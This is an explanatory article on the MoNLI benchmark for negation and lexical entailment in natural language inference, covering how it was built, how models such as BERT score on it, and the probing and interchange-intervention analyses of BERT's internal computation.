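# MoNLI: testing whether language inference models reason about word meaning and negation

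## What MoNLI tests and how the dataset was built

MoNLI, short for Monotonicity NLI, is a dataset of 2,678 pairs of English sentences for testing how neural networks handle word meaning together with negation. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduced it to find out whether a network can learn that "not" reverses the entailment between two words. For example, "dance" entails "move" because whoever dances also moves, but with negation, "not move" entails "not dance". Geiger and colleagues presented the paper in November 2020 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing and interpreting neural networks for language.

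MoNLI was designed to measure more than accuracy. The problem is simple enough that a four-line algorithm gets every example right, so the researchers could also test whether a network that gets the examples right follows the same steps.

### Entailment and monotonicity

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open, which is usually labeled "neutral". The Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* gives examples of each. "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". A premise about a man inspecting a uniform contradicts "The man is sleeping". A premise about an older and a younger man smiling leaves open whether they are laughing at some cats. Five crowdworkers judged each of these pairs, and one chose entailment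 for the last. MoNLI's labels follow from a rule about words instead of the consensus among workers that SNLI uses.

These words are hypernyms and hyponyms. A hypernym is the more general of two words for the same kind of thing, and a hyponym is the more specific. For example, "plant" is a hypernym of "flower", and "flower" is a hyponym of "plant", because every flower is a plant.

What such a containment implies for whole sentences depends on the words around the noun. Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models*, treat those surroundings as a function: a context is a sentence with a gap in it, such as "I ate some … for breakfast", and filling the gap yields a sentence. Some contexts preserve the direction of containment and others reverse it. Written for a function f from sets to sets:

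- f is upward monotone if, whenever A ⊆ B, f(A) ⊆ f(B);
- f is downward monotone if, whenever A ⊆ B, f(B) ⊆ f(A).

Negation is downward monotone, meaning that it reverses the direction of entailment. The people who dance are a subset of the people who move, so "dance" entails "move". Anyone outside the larger set is also outside the smaller one, so "not move" entails "not dance". Likewise, "not holding a plant" entails "not holding a flower", because everyone who is holding a flower is holding a plant.

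These definitions guarantee entailment in one direction only. The reversed inference might also hold, in which case labeling the reversed pair "neutral" would be wrong. Rozanova and colleagues use a stricter, two-way definition that specifies when entailment fails as well as when it holds. In an upward monotone context, the sentence with **a** entails the sentence with **b** exactly when all **a** are **b**. In a downward monotone context, it does so exactly when all **b** are **a**. MoNLI's labels follow this two-way pattern. No pair is a contradiction, because when a word is replaced with a more general or more specific one, the original and new sentences can both be true.

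### How much of natural logic it covers

Natural logic is the study of inferences drawn directly from the wording of sentences, without first translating them into a formal language. It relies heavily on monotonicity. Rozanova and colleagues trace the formal theory to semantic studies of the 1980s and a monotonicity calculus of 1991, and note that later systems add relations between words, such as alternation (roughly, mutual exclusion), that cannot be expressed as containment.

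A full account has to cover many operators. *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019) lists downward monotone determiners ("no", "few", "at most"), verbs ("deny", "avoid"), nouns ("lack of"), adverbs ("hardly", "seldom"), prepositions ("without") and conditionals ("if", "unless"). Some words have different effects in different positions. "Every" reverses containment in the noun phrase next to it and preserves it in the verb phrase, so "Every person bought a movie ticket" entails "Every young person bought a ticket". "Exactly" neither reverses nor preserves containment. A second reversal cancels the first. "All" reverses containment for "workers", but "not all" restores it, so "Not all new workers joined" entails "Not all workers joined".

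MoNLI has one downward monotone operator, "not", and one kind of change, the replacement of a single noun. No example contains two reversals that cancel out or adds an adjective to a phrase. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that this is a small fragment of natural logic and expect their methods to carry over to richer systems. The dataset alone cannot confirm this, since a network could answer every example correctly and still mishandle "few" or "without". The narrow scope does give control, because the right answer depends on just two yes-or-no facts, whether the new noun is more general than the original and whether "not" is present.

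### How the authors built the pairs

The sentences come from SNLI, a large, naturalistic corpus for training and testing models, introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). SNLI's premises are image captions, and crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses, so many MoNLI sentences are about people wearing hats or holding things.

Geiger and colleagues picked a random sentence, either a premise or a hypothesis, from the SNLI training data and chose a noun in it. They looked the noun up in WordNet, a database of English that links words by relations such as "is a kind of", and collected its hypernyms and hyponyms. They kept a candidate only if it occurred in the SNLI training data and gave a grammatical, coherent sentence when it replaced the noun. Each substitution produced two examples, one with the original sentence as premise and the edited one as hypothesis,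 and one with the roles reversed.

The paper's example starts from a sentence about three children who are not holding plants. WordNet lists "flowers" as a hyponym of "plants", so replacing "plants" with "flowers" gives a second sentence, in which the children are not holding flowers. Each sentence serves once as the premise and once as the hypothesis, which gives the first two rows below. Removing "not" from both sentences gives the other two rows, with the labels swapped.

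| Context | Noun in premise | Noun in hypothesis | Label | Part of MoNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The three children are not holding … | plants | flowers | entailment | NMoNLI |
| The three children are not holding … | flowers | plants | neutral | NMoNLI |
| The three children are holding … | plants | flowers | neutral | PMoNLI |
| The three children are holding … | flowers | plants | entailment | PMoNLI |

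*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), a later paper that reuses the dataset, summarizes the rule. Without negation, the label is the relation between the two words, and with negation, it is the reverse. A model must use both the word relation and the negation to get all four rows right. If it only compares the nouns or only checks for "not", it gets two right.

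NMoNLI contains the 1,202 examples in which "not" scopes over the changed word, and PMoNLI contains the 1,476 in which no downward monotone operator does. Each substitution produces one entailment example and one neutral example, so each label has 601 examples in NMoNLI and 738 in PMoNLI. Guessing therefore gives 50 percent accuracy on either part.

The balance does not extend to individual sentences. In the released NMoNLI training file, the sentence about the children and their plants appears with 17 different hyponyms, from "daisies" to "houseplants". The label is always "neutral" when that sentence is the hypothesis and "entailment" when it is the premise. A model could learn some of this without comparing any words, and Geiger and colleagues report signs of statistical artifacts in the data. The range of nouns is also narrow. The researchers sort the 1,202 negated examples under 33 mostly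 general nouns, with 198 under "person" and 100 under "instrument".

The authors did all of this by hand, removing examples they judged unnatural and correcting spelling and grammar in the SNLI originals. Some odd sentences remained, such as "A man is not holding tongues in his hands". This does not affect the label, because the rule applies whether or not a sentence sounds natural.

The released files hold one example per line in JSON format, with six fields:

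- `sentence1` and `sentence2`, the premise and the hypothesis;
- `gold_label`, either "entailment" or "neutral";
- `sentence1_lex` and `sentence2_lex`, the noun that differs, as it stands in each sentence;
- `depth`, the distance between the two nouns in WordNet.

Depth is negative when the hypothesis has the more specific noun and positive when it has the more general one, so "hat" to "sunhat" is −1 and "sunhat" to "hat" is 1. The sign records the relation between the words separately from the label. In NMoNLI, a negative depth always goes with entailment. The size of the number is a rougher guide to meaning, since "plants" is one step from "houseplants" but four from "flowers".

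### Why it stays close to SNLI, and how it differs from earlier sets

MoNLI first served as a challenge test set, which tests a model trained on other data on something underrepresented in that training. A model can fail such a test because it has never seen the vocabulary or because the sentences have an unfamiliar structure. Geiger and colleagues meant to exclude both causes by editing SNLI sentences and using only words that appear in SNLI, so that an SNLI-trained model that failed would be failing on word relations or monotonicity. They avoid the term "adversarial" because they designed the examples around a phenomenon, not to break a particular model. Although MoNLI matches SNLI in words and sentence types, pairs with negation in both sentences are very rare in SNLI, so a model's failure on such pairs doesn't necessarily mean that it can't learn to handle them.

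Like MoNLI, *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) builds its examples by replacing single words in SNLI premises with words that appear in the SNLI training data. Most of the replacements are mutually exclusive with the original, as when a man holding a saxophone becomes a man holding an electric guitar. Of the 8,193 pairs, 7,164 are contradictions, 982 are entailments (mostly synonyms) and only 47 are neutral.

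Such pairs cannot test monotonicity. If two words mean the same thing, their sets are equal, and substituting one for the other preserves truth in any context. If two words exclude each other, neither set contains the other, so there is no direction of entailment to reverse. Glockner and colleagues also warn that their dataset has too many contradictions to be suitable for training. MoNLI has balanced labels, and part of it was later used as training data.

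Two datasets from 2019 also target monotonicity, and both cover far more of it than MoNLI does. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) generated the roughly 36,000 pairs in *HELP* automatically, as extra training material, using sentences from the Parallel Meaning Bank, a corpus with detailed grammatical annotation. Their program located operators such as "every", "no" and "if", computed the direction of monotonicity at each position, and then either substituted WordNet hypernyms or hyponyms or dropped a modifier. Like MoNLI, *HELP* uses each pair in both orders. Automatic generation made some pairs unnatural, including 146 of the 500 they checked. In one, "driving experience" had become "driving happening". They kept such pairs because the dataset was meant for training.

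The same group built MED, the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset, a test set of 5,382 pairs, of which 3,270 are downward, 1,820 upward and 292 non-monotone. Crowdworkers wrote most of it by making a marked part of a sentence more specific, and the rest came from linguistics publications and older test sets. People found the judgments hard. Yanaka and colleagues compared the label that monotonicity predicts with three workers' answers for 15,339 crowd-written pairs, and all three workers chose the predicted label for only 3,354 pairs, about 22 percent.

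MED is better than MoNLI for testing how broadly a model handles monotonicity. But it is poorly suited to studying how the model works internally, because an error on "At most three elephants are blue" could come from the quantifier, the added adjective or the parse. In MoNLI, the intermediate steps are few and known in advance, so researchers can look for those specific steps in the network.

### The network under study: BERT

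Geiger and colleagues tested four models on MoNLI but examined the internal workings of only one, BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced the model in *BERT* (2018). During pretraining, it learns from unlabelled text by predicting hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another in the source. The trainers then fine-tune it for a particular task by adding one output layer and continuing training on labelled examples, here sentence pairs with their NLI labels.

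BERT receives a pair as a single sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of rarer words or punctuation marks. The sequence starts with a special token named CLS (for "classification"), followed by the premise, a separator, the hypothesis and a second separator. Geiger and colleagues used BERT-base, which has twelve layers. They call these layers rows, and each layer computes one vector of 768 numbers for every token. The pair about plants and flowers has 19 tokens, counting the full stops, so BERT computes 228 vectors for it.

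Each layer computes a token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens in the layer below. The vector for "flowers" in the hypothesis can therefore carry information about "plants" in the premise, or about "not", from the first layer on. The CLS token doesn't represent a word. The output layer picks the label from the CLS vector in the last layer, so what the network computes about the two nouns and the negation can affect the label only if it reaches that vector.

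## How models score on MoNLI before and after fine-tuning

The first experiment tested models that had not been trained on MoNLI. In *Modular Representation Underlies Systematic Generalization in Neural Natural Language Inference Models*, an April draft of the MoNLI paper, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) trained three models on SNLI and scored them on SNLI, PMoNLI and NMoNLI. The models were BERT; ESIM, which reads sentences with recurrent networks and aligns the words of the two sentences; and Decomposable Attention, which relies mostly on such alignment. The published version of November 2020 replaced Decomposable Attention with two simpler networks, CBOW and BiLSTM. CBOW combines a sentence's word vectors, ignoring their order, and BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions. ESIM and BERT have the same scores in both versions.

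| Model, trained on SNLI only | SNLI | PMoNLI (no negation) | NMoNLI ("not") |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decomposable Attention | 85.1 | 84.8 | 16.1 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 |

All three models do about as well on PMoNLI as on SNLI, or better, so they can usually tell which of two nouns is more general. On NMoNLI, all three score below the 50 percent that guessing would give.

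BERT's 2.2 percent on NMoNLI is more informative than 50 percent would be, because a model that couldn't compare the nouns would score near 50. To score 2.2, a model has to detect the relation between the nouns in almost every example and then give the answer that would be right without "not". Swapping all of BERT's answers would give it 97.8 percent, higher than its score on PMoNLI. Decomposable Attention follows the same pattern, since swapping its answers would give 83.9 percent, close to its 84.8 on PMoNLI. ESIM fits the pattern less well. Its swapped score would be only 60.6 percent, so "not" probably does change its answer on some examples.

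Larger models fail in the same way. Rozanova and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large, a larger model based on BERT, after it was trained on MNLI, an NLI corpus that covers more kinds of text than SNLI. It scored 95.2 percent on MoNLI's upward monotone examples and 5.3 percent on the downward ones. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) trained BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on SNLI, and each scored 6.0 percent on the NMoNLI test set.

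### Why the models ignore "not"

Geiger and colleagues blame the training data. They searched SNLI for examples with "not" or "n't" in both sentences and found 38, so a model can ignore negation in such pairs with almost no effect on its performance. They then added to the training data MNLI, where about 18,000 examples (roughly 4 percent) have negation in both sentences, and the results were almost exactly the same. They think this is because MNLI's negated examples don't require this kind of monotonicity reasoning either.

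Tan and Blanco's results also suggest that training on more negation is not enough. Before the SNLI training, they gave both models extra training on Wikipedia text, in which the models predicted whether the next sentence would contain a negation. The best versions reached 19.5 percent (BERT-large) and 21.5 percent (RoBERTa-large) on NMoNLI, still far below chance. When the extra training covered only single-word negations, of which "not" is the most common, the scores were 6.0 and 7.0 percent. Predicting whether a negation will appear is a different skill from working out how it affects an entailment, so these results don't settle whether the data or the models cause the low scores. A better test is to train the models on examples where the label depends on "not".

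### Fine-tuning with unfamiliar nouns

Geiger and colleagues therefore divided NMoNLI into 1,002 training examples and 200 test examples. A random division would have made the test too easy, because the same pairs of nouns would appear in both sets. A model could then memorize the label for each pair, such as entailment from "plants" to "flowers" in sentences with "not", and answer the test examples without working out that flowers are plants.

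To rule this out, the researchers substituted different nouns in the training and test examples. For example, "person" is substituted only in training examples and "dog" only in test examples. The test nouns appear in SNLI, which the models had already been trained on. The fine-tuning examples include other nouns with the same relation under "not", but none of them substitute the test nouns under "not". Geiger and colleagues call this setup hard but fair, and they believe a model can pass only by learning to reverse the relation between words in general.

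Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can also damage what a model learned before. The researchers checked for this with inoculation by fine-tuning, a method Nelson Liu and colleagues introduced in 2019. They fine-tuned each SNLI-trained model on different small amounts of NMoNLI and tracked its accuracy on both SNLI and NMoNLI. For each amount, they tried a range of training settings and kept the model with the highest average accuracy across the two datasets.

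| Model | SNLI before | SNLI after | NMoNLI before | NMoNLI after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 56.9 | 39.4 | 96.2 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 90.5 | 2.2 | 90.0 |

ESIM got the higher score on NMoNLI but lost 31 points on SNLI. BERT learned the new task with almost no loss on SNLI, which is one reason the researchers chose to study its internal workings. The success of fine-tuning also supports their diagnosis, since a modest number of suitable examples fixed a failure that 18,000 unsuitable ones had not.

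The April draft gives a higher figure, 94.5 percent, for the BERT model it later examines, a difference of nine answers on 200 examples. That model was chosen by its accuracy on the SNLI and NMoNLI test sets themselves, which tends to make a score slightly too high.

Geiger and colleagues also trained models without any pretraining. Such a model cannot learn that a poodle is a dog if neither word is in its training examples, so it should score about 50 percent. BERT scored 62.3 percent and ESIM 35.5. The researchers take BERT's score as evidence of statistical artifacts in the data. ESIM's score is about as far below 50 as BERT's is above it, perhaps because ESIM learned patterns from the training nouns that led to wrong answers on the test nouns. Artifacts alone do not explain BERT's score of 90 percent, though. In the April draft, a BERT with general pretraining but no SNLI training was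 nearly perfect on the same test, so it probably learned which nouns are more general during pretraining.

### What the 90 percent leaves open

A high score on new nouns is some evidence that BERT learned a general rule about negation. Geiger and colleagues call it weak evidence about BERT's internal workings, because a model can solve a task without representing it the way they have in mind. There are also two reasons to be careful about what the behaviour itself shows.

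The test is small, with only 200 examples. Of these, 88 are listed under "dog" and 64 under "building", so two nouns account for about three quarters of the test. Each substitution supplies two examples, so the score also depends on fewer than 200 independent cases.

The other is that every fine-tuning example contains "not", so a model could get every NMoNLI example right by always reversing the relation between the nouns, without checking for the word. Such a model would fail on PMoNLI, but the paper gives no PMoNLI score after fine-tuning. BERT's steady SNLI score is only indirect evidence against this shortcut. SNLI's hypotheses are freely written and seldom repeat the premise with one noun changed, so a model could reverse its answer only on pairs that do and still score well on SNLI. This is an objection to the design of the test, and none of the scores show that BERT took the shortcut.

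### Learning one direction at the expense of the other

Other experiments have found that training on downward monotone examples can hurt performance on upward ones. Yanaka and colleagues saw this on MED, their broader test set. BERT trained on MNLI scored 82.7 percent on upward examples and 22.8 percent on downward ones. Adding their HELP dataset to the training data raised the downward score to 70.3 but lowered the upward score to 76.0. Always choosing the more common label would give 63.3 on the downward examples, so 70.3 is a modest score. They concluded that accuracy depends on which direction is more common in the training data, and that the models might not be connecting operators such as "every" with the phrases they govern.

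Rozanova and colleagues got more encouraging results on MoNLI with RoBERTa-large. They trained the model on HELP and then tested it on both kinds of MoNLI example. They also tried training it to classify contexts as upward or downward monotone before the HELP training. In these contexts, an "x" replaced the noun, as in "There were no x today", which is downward monotone.

| RoBERTa-large, trained on MNLI and then on | MoNLI upward | MoNLI downward | MED upward | MED downward | SNLI test |
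| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing further | 95.2 | 5.3 | 82.1 | 25.8 | 93.1 |
| HELP | 94.7 | 98.7 | 64.5 | 86.3 | 74.4 |
| contexts, then HELP | 98.8 | 97.2 | 65.2 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

So a model of this type can learn to reverse entailment under "not" and keep it unchanged elsewhere, at least on sentences as simple as MoNLI's. On MED, which has a wider range of operators, accuracy rose on downward examples but fell by about 17 points on upward ones. Accuracy on SNLI also fell sharply, although the extra step made the drop smaller.

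The same researchers trained a smaller BERT model with both steps, and it scored 97.7 percent on MoNLI's downward examples and 21.6 percent on the upward ones, close to what a model that always reverses would get. But this BERT had scored only 40.8 percent on SNLI before the extra training, compared with 90.8 percent for the BERT in the original study, so something else may have been wrong with it.

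### Varying the number and scope of negations

A model also has to work out which words a negation applies to, and whether a second negation cancels the first. *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for this that turns each of the 1,202 NMoNLI examples into a set of six, with up to two negations in different places. In "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse", the negation does not apply to "horse", so replacing "racehorse" with "horse" is a valid inference, as it would be without negation. In "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse", two negations apply to "horse" and cancel out.

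They tested DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT that had already been trained on three general NLI datasets. The table gives its accuracy before further training, after fine-tuning on MoNLI, and after fine-tuning on both MoNLI and ScoNe. A negation is "in scope" if it applies to the substituted noun.

| Negations in the sentence | Reverses entailment? | General NLI data | + MoNLI | + MoNLI and ScoNe |
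| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | no | 82.0 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| One, out of scope | no | 86.0 | 87.5 | 100.0 |
| Two, both out of scope | no | 81.5 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Two, both in scope | no | 91.0 | 8.9 | 100.0 |
| One, in scope | yes | 5.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| One in scope, one out | yes | 5.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

After fine-tuning on MoNLI, DeBERTa gets 96.2 percent on sentences without negation, so it does not always reverse the relation. It also mostly gives the right answer when the negation does not apply to the noun, so it isn't just reacting to the word "not". But its score on sentences where two negations cancel out fell from 91.0 percent to 8.9 percent. It seems to have learned to reverse the relation once if any negation applies to the noun. RoBERTa had the same weakness, scoring 4.5 percent on double negation but 85.4 percent on sentences without negation.

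This is useful evidence about what models can learn from MoNLI, and it counts against calling the result a general theory of negation. It is weaker evidence about whether the original BERT always reversed, because She et al. describe their fine-tuning data only as MoNLI. If that data included the affirmative half, DeBERTa had examples to learn from that BERT did not.

Training on ScoNe itself brought DeBERTa to 100 percent accuracy on all six conditions, but that score doesn't reveal which method the model uses. She et al. give two short programs that solve the whole benchmark. One checks each negation separately, and the other counts the negations in scope and reverses the relation if there is exactly one. Both give the same answers, so telling them apart requires looking inside the network.

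### Results for language models that answer prompts

The models so far learned the task through fine-tuning. She et al. also tested InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, by putting ScoNe questions in a prompt. With the best prompt, which included worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, it got 82 percent overall. That is about 15 points better than a program that ignores negation entirely, which gets four of the six conditions right, or about 67 percent. InstructGPT scored between 89 and 99 percent on those four conditions, but only 69 percent with a single negation in scope and below 50 percent when there was also one out of scope.

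The format of the question made a large difference. The researchers also wrote 74 sets of three unfinished stories, in which a sensible ending depends on understanding the negation. InstructGPT's endings were coherent 92 percent of the time without worked examples and 95 percent with them, so part of its trouble with ScoNe may have come from the question format.

Tan and Blanco tested small open-weight models on NMoNLI in 2026 without giving them any examples. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 43.5 percent, the 3-billion-parameter version scored 48.5, and the half-billion-parameter Qwen2 scored 49.5. These scores are near chance, so they don't point to any particular mistake, as BERT's 2.2 percent does. Additional training on negation raised the larger Llama's ScoNe score from 53.4 to 64.4 percent. But RoBERTa-large trained on SNLI also scores 64.4 percent on ScoNe and only 6.0 on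 NMoNLI, so a model can reach that level while mostly ignoring negation.

Somewhat larger open models can do well on a simpler task. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave models statements such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and asked whether a claim about John was true, false or impossible to determine. Of the seven models, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini Instruct and Gemma 3 12B scored above 85 percent on all three tests. The other four scored below 60 percent when the claim was about a different event from the statement. Qwen3-8B scored 98.9 percent even when it had to find the relevant statement among three. But the task never replaces a noun with a more general or more specific one, so these models could do well on it without being able to tell that "not holding plants" entails "not holding flowers".

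## Looking inside BERT with probes and interchange interventions

To study how the BERT they had fine-tuned on NMoNLI arrives at its answers, Geiger and colleagues compared it with an algorithm. The algorithm, INFER, follows the rule that gives MoNLI its labels:

```
INFER(premise, hypothesis):
    lexrel = relation of the premise noun to the hypothesis noun
    if "not" is present: return REVERSE(lexrel)
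    return lexrel
```

The variable lexrel is "forward" when the premise has the more specific noun, such as "flowers" where the hypothesis has "plants", and "reverse" when the premise has the more general one. The output has the same two values, where forward means entailment and reverse means neutral. For example, if the premise is that the children are not holding plants and the hypothesis is that they are not holding flowers, lexrel is reverse, "not" changes this to forward, and the answer is entailment.

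A network could reach the right label in another way, for instance by mapping particular nouns and "not" directly to an answer. If BERT works like INFER, some vector inside it stores lexrel, the relation between the nouns, with or without "not" in the sentences, and later layers combine it with the negation. Geiger and colleagues therefore had to find out whether BERT stores lexrel and whether it uses it.

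### The 36 candidate locations

BERT computes 228 vectors for the pair about plants and flowers, too many to examine one by one. Geiger and colleagues limited the search to three tokens: CLS, the noun in the premise and the noun in the hypothesis. Each has one vector in each of the twelve layers, which gives 36 locations. The output layer predicts the label from CLS, and lexrel compares the two nouns.

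They also assumed that BERT stores lexrel at the same location for every example. The search leaves out the token for "not" and all the other words in the sentences.

### What the probes found

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a piece of information from a network's internal vectors. At each of the 36 locations, Geiger and colleagues trained one probe to predict lexrel and another to predict INFER's output. They took the idea from Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues, who in 2018 used probes to look inside recurrent networks for the intermediate values of arithmetic problems.

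Geiger and colleagues trained and scored the probes on all of MoNLI, so a probe could do well by memorizing examples. To check for this, they trained control probes on the same vectors with randomly assigned labels, as John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) had proposed. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy minus the accuracy of its control. With two labels, a control should get at least 50 percent by guessing, so selectivity can hardly exceed 50 points. Hewitt and Liang had found that small linear probes are the most selective, and Geiger and colleagues used a linear classifier with four hidden units.

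| Location | lexrel | INFER's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either noun, layers 1 to 12 | readable | readable |
| CLS, layers 1 and 2 | not reliably readable | not reliably readable |
| CLS, layers 3 and 4 | readable | moderate accuracy, low selectivity |
| CLS, layers 5 to 12 | readable | readable |

"Readable" here means that the probe had high accuracy and high selectivity. In CLS, the relation between the nouns (lexrel) becomes readable two layers before the answer does, which fits INFER's order of steps. Geiger and colleagues suggest that CLS might hold lexrel in layers 3 and 4, before BERT uses it to compute the output.

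The results for the nouns are harder to interpret, because probes can read both lexrel and the final answer at every layer. A probe could also work out lexrel there even if BERT has not compared the two nouns. For example, if "houseplants" is always the more specific noun of its pair, the probe only needs to recognize that word in the hypothesis. The control doesn't exclude this, because it assigns random labels to whole examples, and a probe can't predict those labels from one noun. The paper does not discuss this possibility.

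A more general problem is that a probe can find information in a vector even if no later layer uses it to produce the network's answer. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, show this formally with a small network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no effect on the output. The MoNLI paper treats its own probe results as evidence of correlation only.

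### How an interchange intervention works

To find out whether BERT uses the information, Geiger and colleagues changed it and observed the effect on the answer. They called the operation an interchange intervention. It needs two MoNLI examples, a base i and a source j, and one location L:

1. Run BERT on the source and save the vector it computes at L.
2. Run BERT on the base, but at L put the saved vector in place of the base's own.
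3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read off the label.

INFER predicts what should happen if the vector at L plays the role of lexrel. Thomas Icard had argued in 2017 that an algorithm can be treated as a causal model, in which one can set a variable to a new value and work out the consequences. Setting lexrel in the base to its value in the source has a simple effect. If the two examples have the same lexrel, INFER's answer stays the same, and if they differ, it flips. BERT matches INFER on a set of examples S if the following holds for every i and j in S:

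```
INFER[lexrel(i) → lexrel(j)](i)  =  BERT[L(i) → L(j)](i)
```

The left side is INFER's answer on the base after the change to lexrel, and the right side is BERT's answer on the base after the change to the vector. The condition also covers the case where i and j are the same example. The swap then changes nothing, so an example can belong to such a set only if BERT answers it correctly.

In the paper's simplified example of the method, the base is a negated sentence pair about trees and elms, and the source is an affirmative pair about pugs and dogs.

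| | Nouns (premise, hypothesis) | lexrel | "not"? | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | tree, elm | reverse | yes | entailment |
| Source | pug, dog | forward | no | entailment |
| Base after the swap, as INFER predicts | tree, elm | forward | yes | neutral |

Without any intervention, the answer to both examples is entailment. The base has a reverse relation, which its negation turns into a forward one. The source has no negation, so its forward relation is unchanged. If the swapped vector carries only the relation, the base's negation reverses the source's forward relation and the answer becomes neutral. If the vector instead carried the source's final answer, the base's answer would remain entailment.

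If the answer does not change, BERT may still be using lexrel from other vectors, because the swap replaces only one of the base's vectors. By layer 3, for example, information about "elm" could already have spread to other tokens' vectors through the first two layers, and later layers can still use it.

### The search for a location and for matching examples

Testing one location completely takes one swap for every ordered pair of examples, or about 7 million swaps for MoNLI's 2,678 examples. Testing all 36 locations this way would have taken more than 250 million swaps, which was beyond the researchers' computing resources. They instead ran a random sample of swaps at each location, then ran all 7 million at the location that looked most promising, the hypothesis noun in layer 3.

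They recorded the results as a graph. Each example is a node, and an edge joins two examples if swapping in both directions gives the answers INFER predicts. A clique is a set of nodes in which every two nodes share an edge, so here it is a set of examples on which BERT matches INFER completely, as the equation above requires. If BERT matched INFER everywhere, all of MoNLI would form a single clique.

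Requiring a clique is strict, because a single failed swap keeps two examples out of the same set, even if both swap correctly with a third. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of graph too, but accepts sets with a small share of edges missing.

Finding the largest clique in a graph is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every large graph. Geiger and colleagues used a greedy procedure, one that takes the best-looking step each time and never goes back. It works in two stages:

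- It removes the examples with the fewest edges whose swaps change BERT's answer, until every remaining example has at least a minimum number of them. The researchers tried minimums from 1 to 10 and kept the best results. (The appendix words this stopping rule the other way round, apparently by mistake.)
- It then removes the examples with the fewest edges of any kind, until only a clique is left.

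The procedure found four large cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, with no overlap between them. The paper reports that many of the swaps in each clique changed BERT's answer.

The 98 examples in the largest clique cover only 13 of the 69 distinct "hyponyms" in MoNLI. The paper's term probably refers here to hypernyms, the more general nouns, because its table of "hyponyms" for NMoNLI includes "person", "instrument" and "building", and a single sentence about plants appears with 17 different hyponyms in the usual sense. On either reading, the clique is limited to a few kinds of thing. Geiger and colleagues take this as a sign that it reflects a coherent area of meaning and is not a random sample. The narrow range also makes the test easier, because similar nouns tend to have similar vectors. Swapping between two kinds of dog gives weaker evidence of a general record of lexrel than swapping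 between dogs and trees.

### How strong the evidence is

Geiger and colleagues compared their cliques with what chance would produce. If a swap made BERT's answer random, they reasoned, the result would resemble a graph in which each possible edge is present with probability one half. The expected number of cliques of size k among n examples is then

```
C(n, k) × 2^(−k(k−1)/2)
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples from n. The paper prints the exponent without its minus sign, which would make the expected number astronomically large, but its conclusion is correct. It puts the expected number at less than 10⁻⁸ for any size above 20. Recalculating with the minus sign gives about 10⁻¹¹ for k = 21. The comparison is even generous to chance, since an edge requires two correct swaps, and two random answers would both be correct only a quarter of the time.

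So the cliques did not come from random answers. But swaps that had no effect would produce much larger cliques than the ones the researchers found. If BERT got every example right and ignored the vector at L, every swap would leave the answer unchanged, which is what INFER predicts whenever the two examples have the same lexrel. Each substitution in MoNLI produces one forward and one reverse example, so the graph would contain two cliques of 1,339 examples, one for each relation, and about half of all swaps would agree with INFER.

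The table extends this reasoning to other possibilities. Only the results for lexrel and for random answers are in the paper. The rest follow from the paper's definitions and the size of the dataset, and they assume a model that is always right before the swap.

| Effect of a swap at L | Largest cliques | Both relations in one clique? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carries over lexrel | one of 2,678 | yes |
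| Makes the answer random | almost never above 20 | possible |
| Has no effect | two of 1,339, one for each relation | no |
| Carries over the final answer | 1,476 without "not" and 1,202 with it | yes |

Geiger and colleagues knew that a vector might have no effect. They point out that a set with only one relation would prove nothing, because INFER never predicts a change within it. Their procedure therefore looks for swaps that change the answer, and the main evidence comes from swaps between the two relations in cliques that contain both.

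The strength of the evidence from these cliques depends on how evenly each one is divided between the two relations. If the largest has 49 examples of each, it contains 4,802 swaps that change both INFER's answer and BERT's, which would be very hard to explain away. A division of 97 to 1 would be much weaker evidence. If swaps at L usually had no effect, but happened to change BERT's answer in both directions for 7 percent of the pairs with different relations, a single reverse example would have edges to about 94 forward ones. Those would all have edges to one another, making a clique of about 95. The paper reports "many" answer-changing swaps in each clique without giving a number.

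The alternative in the last row of the table is more serious, because a vector that carried the final answer would pass the paper's test. When both examples contain "not", or neither does, carrying over the answer gives the same result as carrying over lexrel. The results can differ only in swaps between a negated and an affirmative example, such as the one with the elms and the dogs. The probes don't exclude this alternative, since they could decode INFER's output as well as lexrel at the hypothesis noun in layer 3.

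The strongest evidence for lexrel would therefore be a large clique that includes both relations, in both negated and affirmative sentences. Such a clique would also be evidence against the idea that fine-tuning on NMoNLI had taught BERT to always reverse the relation, because a model that did so would get the affirmative examples wrong. The paper describes the nouns in the largest clique but does not report how many of its sentences contain "not".

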